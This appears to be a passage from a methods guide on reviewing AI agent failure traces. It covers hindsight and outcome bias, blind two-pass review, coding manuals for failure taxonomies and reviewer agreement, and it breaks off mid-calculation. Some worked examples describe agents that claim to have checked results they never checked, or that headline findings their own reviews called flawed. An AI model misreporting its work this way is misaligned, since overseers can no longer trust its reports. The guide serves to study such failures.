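A reviewer who has to explain a failure may well find an explanation even when the agent did nothing wrong. The flawed tasks in τ-Bench Airline showed how much bad test design can lower a score. Dong and colleagues looked for such problems in 150 traces that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task, but the scoring program rejected a valid result. In another 7, the agent could not have completed the task in its environment. These 23 traces make up 15.3% of the recorded failures (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). There was too little evidence to decide on 5 more.

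One agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts in a forum about books, but the benchmark marked the answer wrong. Another agent was asked to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. A reviewer who trusted the scores might have written *misread the question* for the first trace and *gave up too early* for the second.

The share of scores found to be wrong depends on who checks the traces. Two judge models labelled all 150 traces, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including every trace on which the models had disagreed. Within those 104, the share of wrong scores ranged from 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. Checkers also need to see what the agent saw. When Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and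 Claude found 6 instead of 10.

Dong and colleagues checked each score before anyone diagnosed the failure, and other evaluators should do the same. If the scoring program rejected a valid result, the trace belongs with the successes. If no agent could have completed the task, the evaluator should drop every attempt at it. Evaluators can put undecidable traces in a separate group and report its size. Successes need the same check, since a scoring program can also accept a wrong result. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their study cannot show how often that happens.

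The people who label the errors should not be the ones who check the scores. Checking the scores requires knowing them, and knowing a trace's score changes how a reviewer reads it.

### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that 95% of patients survive, and the patient dies. A reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the surgeon should have seen the death coming. A reviewer with outcome bias may accept the 95% figure and still rate the recommendation lower than if the patient had lived.

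Both biases could affect how reviewers judge the duplicate-rows trace. A reviewer who knows that the agent's answer of 52 was wrong may see the note about duplicates at step 2 as an obvious warning, which would be hindsight bias. It would be outcome bias to judge the average at step 5 more harshly when the answer is 52 than when it happens to be 50.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the founding experiments on hindsight, from 1975. Students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students were not told the outcome. The others read an extra sentence presenting one of the four as true, whether or not it had happened. The average estimate for a British victory was 33.8% in one group not told the outcome and 57.2% among students told that the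 British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts students thought mattered. Students told that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than students told that the Gurkhas had won. This is a problem for reviewers who label traces, because they have to decide which of perhaps a hundred steps deserves attention.

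In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates still shifted by 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8-point shift among students who were not given this instruction. Students asked to guess the estimates of people who had not been told the outcome shifted by 8.7 points.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies, lists one successful attempt to repeat the work and two failures. The successful attempt, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome, and it found a fairly large effect. Many studies have found hindsight bias in other settings, so the two failures are more a reason to doubt the size of the original effect than its existence.

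In 1981, Arkes and colleagues gave 75 physicians the history of a patient with painful, swollen joints and asked for the probability of four diagnoses. Four of the five groups first read which diagnosis was supposedly correct, and each of the four was given a different one. The uninformed group rated two of the diagnoses least likely. Physicians who had read that one of these was correct gave it a probability two to three times as high as the uninformed group did. There was no such effect for the two more plausible diagnoses. Fischhoff had also found that unlikely outcomes changed people's estimates most. If the same holds for traces, hindsight will distort reviewers' judgments most in the surprising failures that evaluators most want to understand.

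### Identical care, different endings

In studies of outcome bias, people judge the quality of a decision, not its probability of success. Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to participants who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. The participants rated the thinking as better when the result was good. Those who were asked agreed that the result should not count, but it still affected their ratings.

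In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anesthesia had injured a patient and wrote a second version of each that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, to judge the care. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The reviewers relied on their own sense of reasonable practice rather than written criteria, so the study cannot show how much a coding manual would have helped.

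A more recent experiment added versions with no outcome, so it can show whether bad outcomes, good outcomes or both distort the judgment. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) gave four cases to 191 Dutch physicians. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of those who saw no outcome rated the care as adequate, compared with 88% of those who saw a good outcome and 44% of those who saw a bad one. In a case of chest pain with poor care, the good outcome caused most of the distortion. The share who called the care adequate was 8% among those who did not know the outcome and 24% among those who knew the patient had recovered. A reviewer who knows that an agent succeeded may therefore excuse its errors.

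The same physicians showed hindsight bias. They estimated the risk of a bad outcome in the abdominal case at 14.9% when the case had no ending and at 32.4% when it ended badly. Neither bias appeared in a headache case with excellent care, and Plaum and colleagues found no sign that years of experience affected the ratings. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored identical decisions 5.25 out of 10 after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one. Most of their written feedback concerned the trainee's process, so asking reviewers to comment on process does not remove the bias.

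In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied groups of doctors discussing a psychiatric patient's risk, based on a real case from a homicide investigation. Halfway through, the researchers told each group one of three outcomes: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had been involved in no incident. The doctors kept their preferred treatment plans but began to build stories that explained the outcome. Those told of a homicide pointed to passages about danger to others that they had previously given less attention. Those told of no incident came to think much better of the original plan. These findings are preliminary and come from a small sample, but they suggest that a reviewer's overall recommendation can stay the same while the evidence cited for it changes, which an evaluator who compares only final labels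 would miss.

Even a good written record does not settle such cases. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* (Zwaan and Singh, 2015) describes a woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. Her physician considered a bowel obstruction, discussed it with her, and agreed to try a constipation remedy before a scan. The next day a scan showed an obstruction. If she had only been constipated, most reviewers would have called the decision to delay the scan good practice. Whether it was an error depends on how likely an obstruction was on the first day, and hindsight distorts reviewers' estimates of that likelihood.

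Warning reviewers about hindsight bias is unlikely to be enough. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, report that knowing about the bias has not been shown to reduce it. The one method with consistent support is to have people explain how the same events could have led to a different result, and even this stops helping if they have to produce more than two or three explanations. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022) reports some contrary evidence. People who already knew an outcome lowered their average estimate from 58.85% to 49.22% when asked what they would have estimated in advance. But they had just given a separate estimate with hindsight, which may have made the difference between the two questions clearer. Hiding the outcome is safer than relying on reviewers to ignore it, and AHRQ PSNet,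 a US government patient safety website, recommends hiding it whenever reviewers classify diagnostic mistakes.

### What successful debates reveal

If reviewers read only failed traces, the outcome can't be hidden from them, and they can't tell which errors matter. Pitre and colleagues built their taxonomy from failed debates, then examined 500 debates that had reached the right answer. They found at least one error in 91.2% of them, and 2.4 errors on average. A reviewer who had seen only failures could have blamed any of those errors for a wrong answer.

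The comparison with failed debates on the same six datasets suggests that some errors matter much more than others.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors of any kind | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Premature consensus (agreeing without checking the answer) | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Persistent wrong framing (keeping a flawed reading of the question after a better one has appeared) | 0.08 | 0.60 |

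Reasoning errors occur in more than a third of failed debates, but they are just as common in successful ones. Someone who looked only at the right-hand column would miss this and might try to improve the models' reasoning. If half of all debates fail, a debate with a reasoning error still has a 50% chance of failing, while one with persistent wrong framing has an 88% chance (0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.08)). Equal rates do not prove that reasoning errors are harmless, because successful debates may contain milder ones, or the other models may have corrected them in time.

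The large differences in the table are less reliable than they look because Pitre and colleagues labelled the two groups differently. For the successes, they had a judge model list any errors it could support with quotations, without showing it the outcome or the reference answer. For the failures, they told the model to describe how each agent had contributed and to end with a sentence on why the debate had failed. Those instructions encourage the model to look for a decisive mistake and to call an early agreement premature.

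Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts differed. Communication errors were found more often in successes (34.6%) than in failures (18.4%), which they attribute mostly to minor problems that appeared only with the blind prompt. They therefore interpret only large gaps. However, knowing the outcome can also produce large gaps, as the 40-point difference in the abdominal pain case shows. The human checks do not rule this out, because the annotators who validated the labels saw only failed debates and had to describe what went wrong.

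Some of the definitions also include the outcome. *Failed recovery after disagreement* originally applied to groups that disagreed and then did not reach a correct final answer, so the definition itself makes the label more common in failures.

A smaller part of the same study gives a better test. To train a system that predicts errors, Pitre and colleagues chose 152 questions, each with one debate that ended correctly and one that ended incorrectly. A different judge model labelled all 304 debates without access to the outcomes, using a version of *failed recovery* that does not mention the right answer. It found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. In the main comparison, this error was 3.5 times as common in failures as in successes.

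Hindsight may not explain the whole change, because the second judge used stricter definitions and the smaller set included coding tasks. Comparing debates on the same question also removes differences in difficulty, so if models tend to agree too early on hard questions, part of the original gap would disappear. Still, the result means that the factor of 3.5 can't be taken as the effect of premature consensus. Persistent wrong framing had the largest gap, but no failed debates have blind labels for it. Running the blind prompt on a random sample of the original failures would show how much of that gap remains.

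### A review in two passes

Reviewers can use the outcome later if they record their first judgments before seeing it. In a radiology study, Moshina and colleagues gave five reviewers 239 screening examinations, of which 110 preceded a cancer diagnosis and the rest were normal or had been false alarms. The reviewers scored each examination without knowing which group it belonged to, then reviewed the 110 again with the later images and laboratory findings.

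In the blind reading, at least two radiologists scored 41 of the 110 pre-cancer examinations (37%) as something other than negative. At least two also did so for 43 of the 90 normal examinations (48%), so these scores were little evidence of cancer. Without the normal examinations for comparison, the 37% could have been mistaken for the share of these cancers that the screening trial had missed. Once they knew the answers, the radiologists agreed that 18 of the 110 had shown an obvious cancer.

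A coordinator who will not label anything should prepare the AI traces. The coordinator removes the score, the reference answer, any test results from after the attempt, and file names that reveal the outcome, but keeps everything the agent could see, including screenshots and error messages. Reviewers receive successes and failures in random order, preferably with both for each task, and are not told the proportions.

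In the first pass, the reviewer reads one step at a time and notes any error, with the evidence for it, before opening the next step. Motavalli and Nestel suggest similar pauses in medical simulations, so that trainees discuss a decision before its consequences appear. Some errors become visible only later, and the reviewer may add them then. In the duplicate-rows trace, for example, the reviewer cannot record *noted fact not used* until step 5. Zwaan and Singh recommend a graded scale instead of a yes-or-no judgment, and a reviewer can use one to record how strong the evidence is for each error. At the end, the reviewer guesses whether the attempt succeeded. If the guesses are nearly always right, the blinding has not worked well, either because information about the outcome leaked or because the errors revealed it.

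The coordinator then locks these labels and reveals the score and the reference answer. In the second pass the reviewer may add, withdraw or change labels, but the original ones stay on file and the reviewer must give a reason for each change. The reasons help separate changes based on new information from those based only on knowing the result. Suppose the reference answer for the duplicate-rows task is 49, because a footnote in the file corrects one measurement from 110 to 10 and both the agent and the reviewer overlooked it. The reviewer should add that error, and anyone can confirm it by opening the file. If the reviewer instead upgrades step 5 from a minor to a serious error because the answer was wrong, no new evidence supports the change.

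Before deciding that an error caused a failure, the reviewer can also write down one way the same steps might have ended in success. The version of the trace that ends in 50 already provides one for step 5.

Evaluators can use Caplan and colleagues' method to measure how much the outcome influences their reviewers. Half of the reviewers receive the version of the duplicate-rows trace that ends in 52, marked as a failure, and half receive the version that ends in 50, marked as a success. If many more reviewers report an error at step 5 in the failed version, the difference comes from the outcome. One pair of traces would be too few to measure the effect well, but twenty pairs might be enough.

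### When experts need the answer

Blind reviewers will miss some errors. A mathematician may not notice a false step in a long proof until a counterexample shows that the conclusion is wrong, and a lawyer may not know that a cited case has been overturned. In such fields the first pass will find too few errors, and it may miss the most interesting ones. The radiologists' review had a related weakness. In the second pass they discussed only the 57 examinations that at least one of them had marked in the first, and automatically counted the other 53 as showing no cancer, so the second pass could not catch any cancer that all five had missed while blind.

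This is a good argument for a thorough second pass on every trace, but not for abandoning the first. An error that a reviewer finds only with the answer can still be real, and an engineer repairing the agent should know about it. But it should not count when the evaluator compares successes with failures. Reviewers who see a wrong final answer know that something must have gone wrong and can often guess where, so they will find more of the hidden errors in failures even if successes contain just as many.

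One compromise is to give the reviewing mathematicians a worked solution in the first pass but hide the agent's final answer and its score. They could then check each step of the agent's proof against a sound one. But they could often still guess the outcome, and they might mark an unusual but valid method as an error because it differs from the solution. Asking them to explain why a step is wrong, not just how it differs, should reduce the second risk.

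Blinding also takes time. If half of the 200 traces are successes, the reviewers read only 100 failures, and they have to return to every trace after seeing the answers. Blind reviewers may also raise many false alarms, as the radiologists did with the normal images. Blinding is worth these drawbacks when the evaluator wants to know which errors distinguish failures from successes, or whether one model makes more of them than another. It is less useful to an engineer investigating why an agent deleted a particular database, who already knows the outcome, needs an explanation immediately, and can test it by running the trace again.

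## Writing the categories and the coding manual

In the first readings, reviewers describe errors in their own words. To turn these descriptions into labels that other people can apply, most AI researchers borrow a procedure from sociology. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss argued that researchers should build theory from their data rather than collect data to test a theory they already hold. Studies of AI failures still use their terms "constant comparison" and "saturation".

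### From notes to categories

The work starts with open coding, in which the reviewer writes a short note on each error without a list of categories to choose from. For the duplicate-rows trace, the notes might read "noted 20 duplicate rows at step 2, averaged all 120 at step 5" and "says at step 7 that it checked the result, but no check in the trace". Notes should describe what happened in the trace this specifically, because nobody can later regroup a note like "careless with data" without rereading the trace.

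Reviewers then group notes that seem to describe the same error. Suppose an agent in another trace writes that a ticket is non-refundable and later promises the customer a refund. The reviewers put their note on this error with the one about the duplicate rows and call the group *dropped a noted fact*.

In constant comparison, reviewers check each new note against the notes already in a group, not just against the group's name. Suppose the next note describes an agent that answered in English although the user had asked for French. Here too the agent ignored information it had, but it never mentioned the request, so the trace doesn't show that the agent had noticed it. The reviewers can widen the group to cover any ignored information or restrict it to facts that the agent itself stated. If they restrict it, a second reviewer can check the label by finding where the agent stated the fact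 and where it ignored it. The note about the French request then starts a new group, *overlooked given information*, and the reviewers add their reason for separating the two groups to the manual as a rule.

Groups also get merged and split, and Li and colleagues wrote down their rules for doing this. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike but differed in their cause, diagnostic signs or remedy. They kept a category only if it had diagnostic or engineering value beyond the existing ones, and added a new one only when several records showed the same mechanism. Under these rules, a group called *failed to verify* would probably split in two. Some agents submit an answer without checking it, and a compulsory check might be enough to fix that. Others, like the agent at step 7, write that they have checked when they have not, so the developer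 also has to stop relying on the agent's own report that it checked. A reviewer can use the trace to tell these two apart. Splitting a group by causes the trace doesn't show would bring back the disagreements that physicians had over biases.

### When to stop

Reviewers usually stop when new traces add no new category, which they call saturation. *Saturation in qualitative research*, a review of how researchers have used the term, quotes Glaser and Strauss's stricter original definition, under which a category is saturated when further cases no longer help the researcher develop its properties. Glaser and Strauss also wanted researchers to seek out groups that "stretch diversity of data as far as possible" before deciding that a category was saturated. By that standard, reviewers who have seen ten unused facts, all in spreadsheets, have not finished with the category, even if no other category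 has appeared for weeks.

The simpler test depends heavily on the sample. Someone who reads a hundred traces of airline customer service will eventually stop meeting new errors, but will have learned nothing about how coding agents damage databases. Even for traces of the same sort, a short run without a new category proves little. If one trace in ten contains an error that is missing from the list, two traces in a row will contain no such error 81% of the time (0.9²). After *n* randomly chosen traces with nothing new, the share of similar traces that would need a new category could still be as high as

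1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

with 95% confidence. That is 22% after 12 traces and 2% after 150.

The interview study *Dynamic resilience and adaptation among Chinese military veterans* shows how to decide when to stop by using a rule rather than a sense of being finished. The researchers built their codes from 25 interviews, held 12 more aside as a test, and decided in advance to stop after two consecutive interviews with nothing new. They also looked for cases that might contradict their categories. All 12 interviews fitted the existing codes. Two in a row is a lenient rule, as the calculation shows, but because it was stated, readers can check whether the researchers kept to it.

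In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, four annotators coded 150 failed cases and needed no categories beyond their refined list. They wisely claimed saturation only "for our sample", since all three tools in it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and repaired Python code. Coding until no new categories appear also takes a lot of time. The pilot on 50 traces took about 100 person-hours and the main study about 620, or roughly four person-hours per case, with two annotators on each case.

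A sample stretched for diversity is right for writing the categories, but counting the errors afterwards takes a random or weighted one.

### Fifteen traces and a kappa of 0.88

The best-known product of this procedure is MAST, a list of failure modes in multi-agent systems. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six experts study 150 traces of programming and mathematics tasks from five systems chosen to cover different goals and ways of interacting. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Even if the experts divided the traces equally, they had only about 50 minutes for each. They stopped when further traces gave no new insight, and ended up with 14 failure modes in three groups.

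| Group | Number of modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 5 | Repeating finished steps; not recognising when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 6 | Withholding information from another agent; acting against one's own stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 3 | Ending the task too early; checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

Three expert annotators then tested the definitions. In each round they independently labelled five traces drawn at random from the original collection, discussed every disagreement, and reworded, added, merged or removed modes. After three rounds and about ten hours of discussing disagreements, their kappa averaged 0.88.

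This figure shows that three people who had worked out the definitions together came to apply them in nearly the same way. That is an achievement for traces of this length, but much of what they agreed on may not have been written down. For instance, the published definition of *step repetition*, "unnecessary reiteration of previously completed steps", doesn't specify when repeating a step is necessary. The annotators had presumably settled that in discussion, and an outsider with only the written definition might decide differently.

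The figure also doesn't show that 15 traces are enough. Agreement on five traces can vary a good deal by chance, and a team that stops once agreement is high is more likely to stop after a lucky round. The rounds also barely tested the rarer modes. When a judge model later applied MAST to 1,642 traces, *information withholding* made up only 0.85% of the labels it assigned, so the annotators may have seen no cases of it in their 15 traces and agreed only that it was absent.

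Cemri and colleagues also tested the definitions on two systems and two benchmarks that they had not used to write them. Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 with no further changes to the list. This is better evidence, because the definitions had to work on unfamiliar material. However, the paper does not say that the annotators were new. The released human-labelled data from all these agreement studies contains 21 traces, which suggests that only about six came from this round.

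Cemri and colleagues also used the categories to try to fix ChatDev, a multi-agent system that imitates a software company, with agents playing roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. In some traces, the chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement, which MAST classes as *disobey role specification*. The team rewrote the agents' instructions so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, the gain of 9.4 percentage points that the paper highlights.

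The set had 32 tasks, so the gain is only three more successes, 11 instead of 8. That could easily be chance, and the paper reports repeated runs for another system but not for this one. The new instructions also told the agents that check the work to concentrate on edge cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from correcting the roles. On a second benchmark, HumanEval, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3%. The experiment shows how a label can be used to choose a repair, but it is weak evidence that this repair was the right one.

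### Five rounds for research agents

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, followed much the same procedure for agents that carry out a research project from first idea to written report. Their 800 traces come from eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Experts read the logs, code, data and reports without a checklist, and their notes became 45 failure patterns. Three experts then labelled a sample of 50 traces and revised the patterns over five rounds, reaching a kappa of 0.85 in the last.

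That is about the same agreement as for MAST, with three times as many categories and a larger sample. But Fei and colleagues describe only one sample of 50 for all five rounds, so by the end the experts may have been relabelling traces they had already discussed. The experts also agreed more often on errors that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the report, than on errors that require judging how the agent reflected on its own work. For this reason, the team treats the patterns in its "cognitive depth" group as less certain.

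Three of the 45 patterns are close relatives of *dropped a noted fact*, and they differ mainly in when the lapse occurs:

- In a *retrieval-to-action gap*, the agent finds relevant knowledge and does not use it in designing its experiment.
- In *unremediated adversarial evidence*, it acknowledges contrary evidence during the analysis and ignores it in the conclusions.
- In *uncorrected self-awareness*, it identifies a severe flaw while reviewing its own work and delivers the work unchanged.

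One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It called the headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review section, yet it opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Fei and colleagues file this case under *unremediated adversarial evidence*, but *uncorrected self-awareness* fits at least as well because the agent identified the flaw itself. If reviewers apply both labels, they count one failure twice. The two patterns appear in 60.8% and 82.5% of the traces, and an unknown share of these cases is the same behaviour labelled twice.

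Another boundary in the same taxonomy is much easier to apply. If the agent's review misses a fatal flaw, the label is *failure to gate critical flaws*, and if the agent recognises the flaw but leaves it in, the label is *uncorrected self-awareness*. A reviewer can tell them apart by looking for a sentence in which the agent names the flaw.

### One label or several

Allowing a trace to carry more than one label can affect which error looks most common. Suppose 100 failed traces contain only two kinds of error. In 30, the agent ignores a noted fact, in 20 it fails to verify its answer, and in 50 it does both, ignoring the fact first.

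| Rule | Dropped a noted fact | Failed to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Label only the earliest error | 80 | 20 |
| Label only the error closest to the final answer | 30 | 70 |
| Label every error | 80 | 70 |

The agents' behaviour is the same in every row.

When a failure fits several categories but gets only one label, the order in which the categories are tested can determine the label. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three small Polish-language models on tasks that require calling tools. A program gave each failure one label by testing for the categories in a fixed order, starting with wrong final answers. For one of the models, Llama-PLLuM-8B, it classed 130 of 140 failures as arithmetic errors. But 90 of the 140 combined a wrong answer with signs of trouble in using the tools, mostly calls in the wrong order. Reversing the order of the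 tests would have changed the label of 101 failures, most of them to tool-use errors. Prejzner therefore based the conclusions about this model on counts of every sign of trouble. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) withdraws a ranking of failure types for a similar reason.

Giving each failure one label is useful because the category shares add up to 100%, each failure can go to one team for repair, and reviewers can't avoid a hard decision by ticking every box. Asking for several labels also gives reviewers more ways to disagree. In *Repair or Resample?*, where a case could have any combination of four labels, all three annotators chose exactly the same combination in only 52% of 536 cases. However, Pitre and colleagues allow several labels because failures in a group of agents can have several interacting causes, and a single label records only one.

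*CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in pairs, compromises by giving each failure one primary symptom and any number of secondary ones, with short excerpts as evidence. Evaluators still need a rule for choosing the primary symptom. Recording every error and its step is the safer default, because an evaluator can later pick one label per trace by any rule and check whether the ranking holds under a different one. If only one label was recorded, the evaluator would have to reread the traces to do this.

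### The first error and the decisive one

If annotators are to record a single error, the manual has to specify which one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, a 2025 study of multi-agent systems, asks for the decisive error. For each failure, three experts named the agent mainly responsible and the step where it went wrong, and explained the mistake. They marked the answers they were unsure of and discussed those until everyone was persuaded, rather than taking a majority vote.

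Engineers most want to know about decisive errors. An error is decisive if the attempt would have succeeded without it, but a reviewer can't tell that from the trace. The reviewer must also know that the attempt failed, so the label can't be part of a blind first pass. The version of the duplicate-rows trace that ends in 50 has no decisive error, although the agent makes the same mistake at step 5.

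The first error is easier to find because reviewers only have to read in order, but it may be a slip that the agent later corrected. Li and colleagues use an intermediate rule, assigning a failure to the stage where the evidence shows that the responsible defect entered or, if the evidence doesn't show that, to the defect's first visible sign. For example, if an agent writes a wrong answer because it misunderstood the goal, the rule places the failure in understanding the goal rather than in writing the answer.

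For most purposes, reviewers can record each error, the step where it occurred, and whether the agent corrected it. The first uncorrected error can then be found automatically from these records. Decisive errors can be identified in the second pass or, preferably, through an experiment that reruns the trace.

Labels attached to specific steps are also easier to check. In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators picked the same point of failure in 74% of cases, so people can often agree on a location. Steps are less suitable for counting errors. The 27 clicks on one button in the audit by Dong and colleagues could count as 27 errors or one. An agent that works in many small steps will also have a lower error rate per step than one that does the same work in a few large ones. And some errors, like an agent's gradual drift from its goal, have no single location. Fei and colleagues keep a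 separate set of eight patterns for errors that spread across stages. A sensible approach is to cite steps as evidence and count the traces that contain each error at least once.

### How many categories, and what to do with the rest

MAST has 14 categories, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* has 25 under nine headings, Fei and colleagues have 45, and Li and colleagues have 65 in 16 families. A longer list can point to more specific repairs, but it also has more boundaries for reviewers to confuse and fewer examples of each category. One of the 45 research-agent patterns occurred only once in 800 traces and another only three times, and Fei and colleagues call even those cases borderline. Such rare categories can stay in the manual as a warning of what might happen, but they have too few examples to measure agreement or compare models.

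Grouping the categories into families makes it easier to choose how specific to be. Reviewers use the most specific label that the evidence supports, and the evaluator reports results at whichever level has enough cases and agreement. If reviewers keep confusing two labels and the same fix would work for both, the evaluator should merge them.

Every manual also needs an *other* and an *unclear* option, since a reviewer without them will force odd traces into the nearest category. *Other* is for an error that the reviewer can describe but that fits no category, while *unclear* is for a trace that doesn't contain enough information to decide. If reviewers often choose *other*, the list probably lacks a category. Frequent use of *unclear* means the developers need to record more of what the agent does.

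The taxonomy by Li and colleagues shows how easily such options blur. It has general labels for failures whose overall source is clear but whose details are not. The one for failures outside the agent was the third most common type in their GitHub records, at 6.4%, which is useful to know because those records could be worth a second look. But the *mixed* label covers both failures to which the agent and its surroundings contributed and failures where the evidence doesn't settle the source, so a reader can't tell which the reviewer meant.

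### A complete manual entry

A name and a one-line definition leave too much to the reviewer's judgment. The entry for *noted fact not used*, a more cautious name for *dropped a noted fact*, could read as follows.

| Part | Instruction to reviewers |
|---|---|
| Label | *Noted fact not used* (in version 1: *dropped a noted fact*) |
| Definition | The agent states a fact that bears on the task. A later step depends on that fact but proceeds as if the agent did not know it, and the agent gives no reason. |
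| Apply the label if | The agent stated the fact in its own words before the faulty step, and you can cite both steps. Apply it whether or not the final answer is right. If the agent later corrects the error, apply it and record the step of the correction. |
| Do not apply it if | (a) The fact appears only in a tool result or the user's request: use *overlooked given information*. (b) The agent gives a reason for setting the fact aside, even a poor one: use *unsound reason*. (c) The later step doesn't depend on the fact, for example if the agent notes duplicate rows and then lists the column names. |
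| Clear case | At step 2 the agent notes that 20 of 120 rows are duplicates. At step 5 it averages all 120. Label step 5 and cite step 2, whether the agent reports 52 or 50. |
| Near miss | At step 2 the agent notes the 20 duplicates. At step 4 it writes that they are probably repeat measurements and should count. At step 5 it averages all 120. The agent considered the fact and drew a doubtful conclusion, so use *unsound reason*. |
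| Boundary with *failed to verify* | Had the agent already stated the fact that exposes the error? If so, use *noted fact not used*. If only a further check would have revealed the error, use *failed to verify*. Both can apply to one trace. In the clear case, the agent also claims at step 7 to have checked the result, and the trace shows no check. Label that step *claimed a check it did not perform*, which belongs to the *failed to verify* family. |
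| If in doubt | If the trace does not show what the later step did, perhaps because the code is missing, choose *unclear*. Write any idea about why the agent ignored the fact in the hypothesis field. |

The near-miss example and the boundary rule matter most, because reviewers rarely disagree about clear cases. Li and colleagues found agreement of about 0.3 to 0.4 in their pilot, largely because the boundaries between categories were ambiguous. They rewrote the boundary rules and later trained a second annotator on separate cases. This annotator, who could not see the earlier labels, agreed with them on the type of failure at a kappa of 0.65 for the GitHub records and 0.72 for those from the literature. Those figures are lower than MAST's 0.88, but they come from 230 records and a much longer list of categories, and the test is closer to what an outsider would face. An evaluator can make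 the test stricter by giving the manual to someone who took no part in the discussions and answering none of their questions.

### When definitions drift

Reviewers' understanding of a category changes as they read, even if nobody edits the manual. Suppose that by trace 60 they have seen several agents mention the duplicate rows in the final report but still give the average of all 120 rows. One reviewer decides that disclosing the fact counts as using it and stops applying *noted fact not used* to these agents, so the label covers less at trace 150 than it did at trace 10.

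Drift in how reviewers apply a label can look like a difference between models. If reviewers read 100 traces from one model and then 100 from another, and start applying a label more freely halfway through, they might assign it to 20% of the first model's traces and 30% of the second's even though the two models behave alike. Reading the traces in random order spreads the drift over both models, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves both rates wrong. To detect drift, a coordinator can mix 20 early traces in with the last ones, without telling reviewers which are repeats, and compare the new labels with the old.

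Deliberate changes to the manual have the same effect, and they are often necessary. In *Repair or Resample?*, the annotators agreed least about a category for repeated or stalled progress (kappa 0.374). It accounted for 86 of the 123 labels the team added in the final annotation, so the annotators had often missed it the first time. The team then wrote an explicit rule for it. During the main coding for *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, the four annotators could propose new labels or definitions at any time and reviewed the proposals as they came in. This catches problems early, but two traces labelled a week apart may have been labelled under different rules, so each label should be stored with the version of the manual used.

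Li and colleagues went back to the records they had already coded after every addition, renaming, split or merger, and froze the taxonomy only when this pass turned up no more recurring failures without a category. With hundreds of long traces that is a lot of reading, but not every change requires all of it:

| Change to the manual | Traces to read again |
|---|---|
| Renaming a label or merging two | None; the coordinator can replace the old names |
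| Splitting a label or narrowing its definition | Those that carry the label |
| Widening a definition | Those that do not carry the label |
| Adding a category | All of them, starting with *other* and the neighbouring labels |

Teams are most likely to reread too few traces when they widen a definition, because the traces they need to check again are the ones without the label. If reviewers decide after 150 traces that *noted fact not used* should also cover facts that another agent stated, and 30 traces already have the label, any new cases will be among the other 120.

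## Measuring agreement between reviewers

Raw agreement is the share of traces on which two reviewers, working independently, make the same decision about a label. Some of this agreement will be due to chance. If each reviewer applies the label to half the traces at random, their decisions will match about half the time. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how much agreement chance alone would produce.

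### Cohen's kappa from a two-by-two table

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to express that comparison as a single number. Suppose reviewers A and B read the same 200 traces and decide whether *noted fact not used* applies to each one.

| | B applies the label | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the label | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| A does not | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

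They agree on 170 traces, so raw agreement is 0.85. To estimate chance agreement, keep each reviewer's overall rate and imagine that their decisions are otherwise unrelated. Each applies the label to half the traces, so both would apply it to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of them, and neither would apply it to another 25%. Chance agreement is 0.50. If A applies the label at rate *a* and B at rate *b*, the general formula is:

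chance agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The reviewers could have beaten chance by at most 0.50, and they beat it by 0.35. Kappa is the second number divided by the first:

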